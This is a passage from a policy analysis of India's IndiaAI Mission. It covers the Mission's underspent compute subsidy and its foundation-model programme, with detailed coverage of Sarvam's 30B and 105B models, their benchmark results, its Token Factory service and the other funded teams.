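The design of the compute subsidy explains much of the low spending. At 40% of the average L1 price, the government pays about ₹46 for each GPU-hour. If 7,418 GPUs ran continuously for a year, the subsidy would be roughly ₹300 crore, while the planned compute budget averages ₹913 crore a year. The government could therefore sign up almost four times its target number of GPUs and spend only a third of the money. Some of the saving is real, because the government got companies to pay for the hardware.

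But underspending on compute is also a sign of underuse, and the underspending extends beyond compute. The ministry planned 120 teaching laboratories under its skills programme for 2025-26. It had 27 running in February 2026, and Vaishnaw gave the same number in July. The pay-per-use subsidy doesn't explain that shortfall, since it doesn't apply to laboratories. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission*, a budget analysis, also found that the pillars other than compute were getting little funding.

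That analysis put the compute subsidy "disbursed" by early February 2026 at more than ₹1,100 crore, over 85% of it for Indian generative AI models. The Mission cannot have paid out that much, because IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all seven pillars. The ₹1,100 crore is most likely the value of the subsidies the government had approved, which it pays as teams use their GPUs.

The ₹1,100 crore figure may also be a units error. Outlook Business put the subsidy paid under the GPU scheme at about ₹111.85 crore, which is ₹1,118.5 million. Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would be 88% of that, consistent with Takshashila's "over 85%". Under either explanation, the amount paid was far below ₹1,100 crore.

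To use its whole outlay, the Mission would now have to spend much faster. If it spent all of its revised ₹800 crore in 2025-26 and spends all of its ₹1,000 crore in 2026-27, it will have used ₹1,819 crore, or 18% of the total, with two financial years left. Spending the remaining ₹8,553 crore in that time would require about ₹4,300 crore a year, more than four times the current budget. The skills programme has eight years of funding, which relaxes the deadline slightly, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the outlay. MeitY's agencies must also return unspent grants from large programmes at the end of each year, so leftover money does not build up.

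The five-year purchase of GPU time could close much of this gap, but it would also make spending a worse measure of progress. Until now, low spending has meant that few people were using the GPUs. Once the government pays for GPU time in advance, it could spend its whole compute budget even if the GPUs sit idle.

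## Indian foundation models: Sarvam and the other teams funded

Teams building foundation models account for most of the compute subsidy the Mission has committed. One of them, Sarvam, released a 105-billion-parameter model in March 2026, three months after the latest date the IT minister had forecast. Anyone can download the model, and it did very well in Indian languages in Sarvam's own tests. Independent testers ranked its general ability below that of American and Chinese models of similar size.

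### A forecast of eight to ten months

MeitY invited proposals for Indian models on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. At the launch of the call, Vaishnaw told reporters that at least six developers could each build a model in four to six months if all went well, or within "eight to 10 months on the outer limit" (Business Standard, 2025), which meant by 30 November 2025.

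Sarvam, the first team the government chose, missed its deadline. It had committed to finishing within six months of its selection in April 2025, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025). The government later forecast a national language model by the end of 2025, according to the headline of Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*. Sarvam showed its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and announced their release on 6 March, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*.

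Vaishnaw's forecast period began before the ministry had selected any team, and the ministry took almost three months to choose Sarvam. Sarvam then took ten months and a week from selection to release, so the forecast was nearly right for the work itself.

The forecast was less accurate about the number of developers. In a reply to Parliament in August 2026, the government named four whose models had launched: Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Avataar. Chariot became the fifth in November, 22 months after the forecast, though the August list may be incomplete.

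Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters, by the end of May 2025, within even the optimistic estimate, but had built it on Mistral Small, a French company's model. Sarvam-M might still have qualified for support, because MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), which announced the call, required training on Indian datasets but did not mention training from scratch.

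### From 506 proposals to 20

The call drew 67 proposals at first, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and 506 by the end of April 2025. Only 43 of them were for large language models, according to IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, whose remarks Outlook Business reported in *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*.

The government selected Sarvam on 26 April 2025 and announced Soket, Gnani and Gan on 30 May. By February 2026 it had 12 teams, listed in the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The other eight were Avataar, BharatGen (a group led by IIT Bombay), Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab. By July the government had identified 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

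Officials still disagree about whether the large models are multimodal. Vaishnaw called them language models in his July reply, and his deputy called them multimodal in a reply two weeks later. This matters because the Cabinet approved multimodal models, and Sarvam's 105B handles only text.

Applicants keep the intellectual property in their models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The public therefore gets a model only if its developer releases it. Singh promised that the government-sponsored language models would be publicly available after Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, and others pressed for this. It is unclear whether the promise also covers speech and video models.

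### What Sarvam received

Yotta supplied the 4,096 H100 GPUs in Sarvam's six-month award. Outlook Business reported that ₹98.68 crore of the ₹246.71 crore bill was subsidy, but the Press Information Bureau counts the whole ₹246.72 crore as "financial and compute support" to the company.

The government's expected stake in Sarvam may explain the difference. In return for its support, the government holds compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must convert into shares. Officials expect these to become 1–2% of the company in a funding round that values it at about $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, which relays an Economic Times report.

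At about ₹90 to the dollar, ₹98.68 crore would buy 0.7% of Sarvam at that valuation, while the full ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.8%. The government may therefore have covered the entire bill, with 40% as subsidy and the rest in exchange for debentures. That would fit the unnamed source's claim that model builders get their compute free. It is uncertain because debentures often convert at a discount, which would give the government more shares for its money, and because Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has described the support simply as a 40% discount.

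### The 30B and 105B models

Both models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model's parameters among many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model. The 105B model has 128 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on, so about 10 billion of its parameters are active for each token. The 30B model activates about 2.4 billion.

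Sarvam trained its 30B and 105B models from scratch in India, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. It used 16 trillion tokens for the 30B model and 12 trillion for the 105B. The data included web pages, code, mathematics, specialist texts and a large amount of synthetic text generated by other AI models. A "substantial portion" of the training budget went to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but the company does not give a percentage.

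After this pre-training, Sarvam fine-tuned the models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or useful answers. The models' weights (trained parameters) are on Hugging Face and the government's AIKosh platform under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

The final training runs probably used only a small part of the award. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. If an H100 sustains 0.4 petaflops, pre-training the 105B would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and the 30B about 160,000, out of roughly 18 million in the award. Even if the runs took five times as many GPU-hours, they would have used less than a fifth of the award. Experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and other models must have used some of the remainder, and some GPUs may have been idle.

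The ministry announced that Sarvam would build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, but the company's largest so far has 105 billion. The 12% difference in size matters little, since data and training affect quality at least as much.

### How good they are

Sarvam's published scores put the 105B roughly level with similar-sized open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an independent assessment from April, is less favourable. The table compares the 105B with GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

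| Test | Run by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | Sarvam AI | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | Sarvam AI | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Sarvam AI | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| Tau2 (tasks using tools) | Sarvam AI | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| Intelligence Index (overall) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |
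| TerminalBench Hard (computer tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 1.5% | 20.5% | – |

Artificial Analysis also found the 105B better than GLM-4.5-Air at some tool-use tasks. But both Sarvam models often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, which is a serious fault in a model meant for public services. The 30B scored 12 on the overall index, against 30 for the best model of its size in the comparison.

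Sarvam's own report also misstates the 30B model's score on a 2025 mathematics contest. The text gives 88.3, which is the 105B model's score, but the table gives 80.0.

Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages by translating 110 English prompts into 22 languages, each in the native script and in Roman letters. It used Google's Gemini 3 to choose the better of two models' answers. The 105B model won 90% of its comparisons on average, and the 30B won 89%. Sarvam published the prompts so that others can repeat the test. However, translated English questions may differ from what people in Odisha or Manipur would ask, and an AI judge may miss errors that a native speaker would notice. Artificial Analysis' results do not cover Indian-language performance, so the only evidence for Sarvam's most important claim is still its own test.

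The best open-weight models are now far ahead of both. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026 and about three months behind the best closed models. In April, Sarvam's 105B had scored little more than half as much as gpt-oss-120B.

### Chinese models on Sarvam's platform

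On 17 November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a paid service that lets businesses use AI models running in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam's 105B in the catalogue alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro, two models from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai and one from Google. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan told a Bengaluru conference the same day that India could become a "digital colony" if it relied on foreign models.

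Critics online accused Sarvam of abandoning its mission. The founders replied that they were still building Indian models and needed revenue to pay for them, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). They also said private money had paid for all the chips behind the service.

On 25 November S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said the ministry did not see "any misuse" of the Mission's support. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as basing this partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so his statement was not an independent audit. The founders' account is plausible, since Sarvam had raised about $309 million in its latest round. Sarvam had access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by August, a newer type than the H100s in its award. But the Mission's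 pool also includes Blackwell chips, so the chip type does not prove who paid.

Using separate GPUs does not fully resolve the critics' objection, because a public subsidy for training frees a company's own money for other uses. But even the full ₹246.71 crore is only about 9% of what Sarvam raised in that round, so it could probably have opened Token Factory without the subsidy.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is fair to question Sarvam but blame government policy more. They argue that the Mission supports a few chosen companies when it should help many firms experiment, including in chips, data and security. They cite ThePrint's analysis, which found that model builders held 83% of the compute subsidies committed by 8 October, while researchers, students and fellows held 0.8%. This is a good argument for giving researchers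 more but a weaker one for giving model builders less, because training is expensive and most of the GPU pool is idle.

### What "indigenous" means in practice

Sarvam's 105B is indigenous in that an Indian company trained it from scratch in India. But the project used Nvidia's chips and technical support, and Nvidia has since invested $75 million in the company. The model's design also borrows from Chinese research, including multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced. Developers everywhere use one another's published methods in this way, and most use Nvidia's chips.

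The Chinese models on Token Factory were not developed in India, but they run there, which may be enough for privacy. Raghavan and Krishnan defended the service by pointing out that users' data stays in the country, and Krishnan said that government departments use open-weight models for the same reason.

This defence weakens one of the main arguments for training Indian models. If a Chinese model running on an Indian server keeps data in India, the country does not need its own model for that purpose. It would still need one to control what the model learns, to serve languages that foreign developers neglect, or to protect itself in case foreign companies stop releasing their best models. Models already downloaded would keep working but would soon be outdated.

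### The other teams

MeitY gave a size for each of the first four projects when it announced them.

| Team | Promised in 2025 | Launched by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Open-source 120B language model | 30B and 105B models, both downloadable |
| Soket | Open-source 120B model for Indian languages | See Chariot below |
| Gnani | 14B voice model | Speech-to-speech model |
| Gan | 70B model for generating speech | See Chariot below |

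Chariot launched a language model and a speech generator on 26 November 2026. According to the news agency IANS, it is one of the first four teams selected. Sarvam and Gnani still use their old names, so Chariot is probably the new name of either Soket or Gan. If so, the other has not yet appeared on the official lists of launched models.

Many AI systems break text in Indian scripts into more tokens than English text, which makes them slower and more expensive to use in Indian languages. Chariot's method, IndicShift, represents 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters. The company reports that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's system, and that models trained with it do 5–8% better in Indian languages for the same compute. IndicShift is open source, so others can check these figures. The ministry did not announce a parameter count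 or a licence for Chariot's models.

BharatGen has launched several multilingual models, and Avataar has launched a video generator. The official replies to Parliament name these models and Gnani's, but do not give test results or licences, or say where to download the models. *IndiaAI Mission* reports only that the eight small models are at "various stages of development and deployment".

### Indian languages or the frontier

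Since the call for proposals, the Mission has aimed for models that can compete with leading foreign ones and that meet India's own needs. Vaishnaw said that India would build a model to compete with ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1, according to The New Indian Express's *India Will Build World-Class AI Model* (2025). Deccan Herald reported that at the same briefing he promised affordable models suited to Indian languages and culture. In May 2025, he asked the selected teams to aim for the global top five in their sectors.

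A model can serve Indian users well without matching the world's best at everything. In a 2025 column, Narayanan welcomed the call's emphasis on specialised models and quick results, while describing them as first steps.

There are signs of demand for such models. Sarvam's technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system, as Dhruvaraj reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026). The company's revenue rose from ₹1.5 crore to ₹45.1 crore in a year. NVIDIA states that Sarvam "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians", but that figure is India's whole population, not a count of Sarvam's users.

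Foreign companies have a much larger share of the Indian market. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, and Indians spent ₹112.8 crore on it between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous financial year. Even on Sarvam's own servers, one DeepSeek model was handling more than 450 billion tokens a day in November.

Raghavan argues that India also needs very large models, because small ones cannot handle advanced work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Another argument concerns security, since the United States or China could use access to their models as leverage. But a large Indian model is hard to justify on commercial grounds alone, because it now has to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. The goal of serving Indian languages is cheaper to pursue and suits India better, though foreign models are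 also improving in those languages.

The government is now backing the more ambitious goal by continuing to support a trillion-parameter Sarvam model. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), Sarvam planned in late August to launch it within six months, which would mean by the end of February 2027. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Sarvam investor Lightspeed, expects it to be "very globally competitive". It would still be smaller than the top models from Moonshot and Alibaba.
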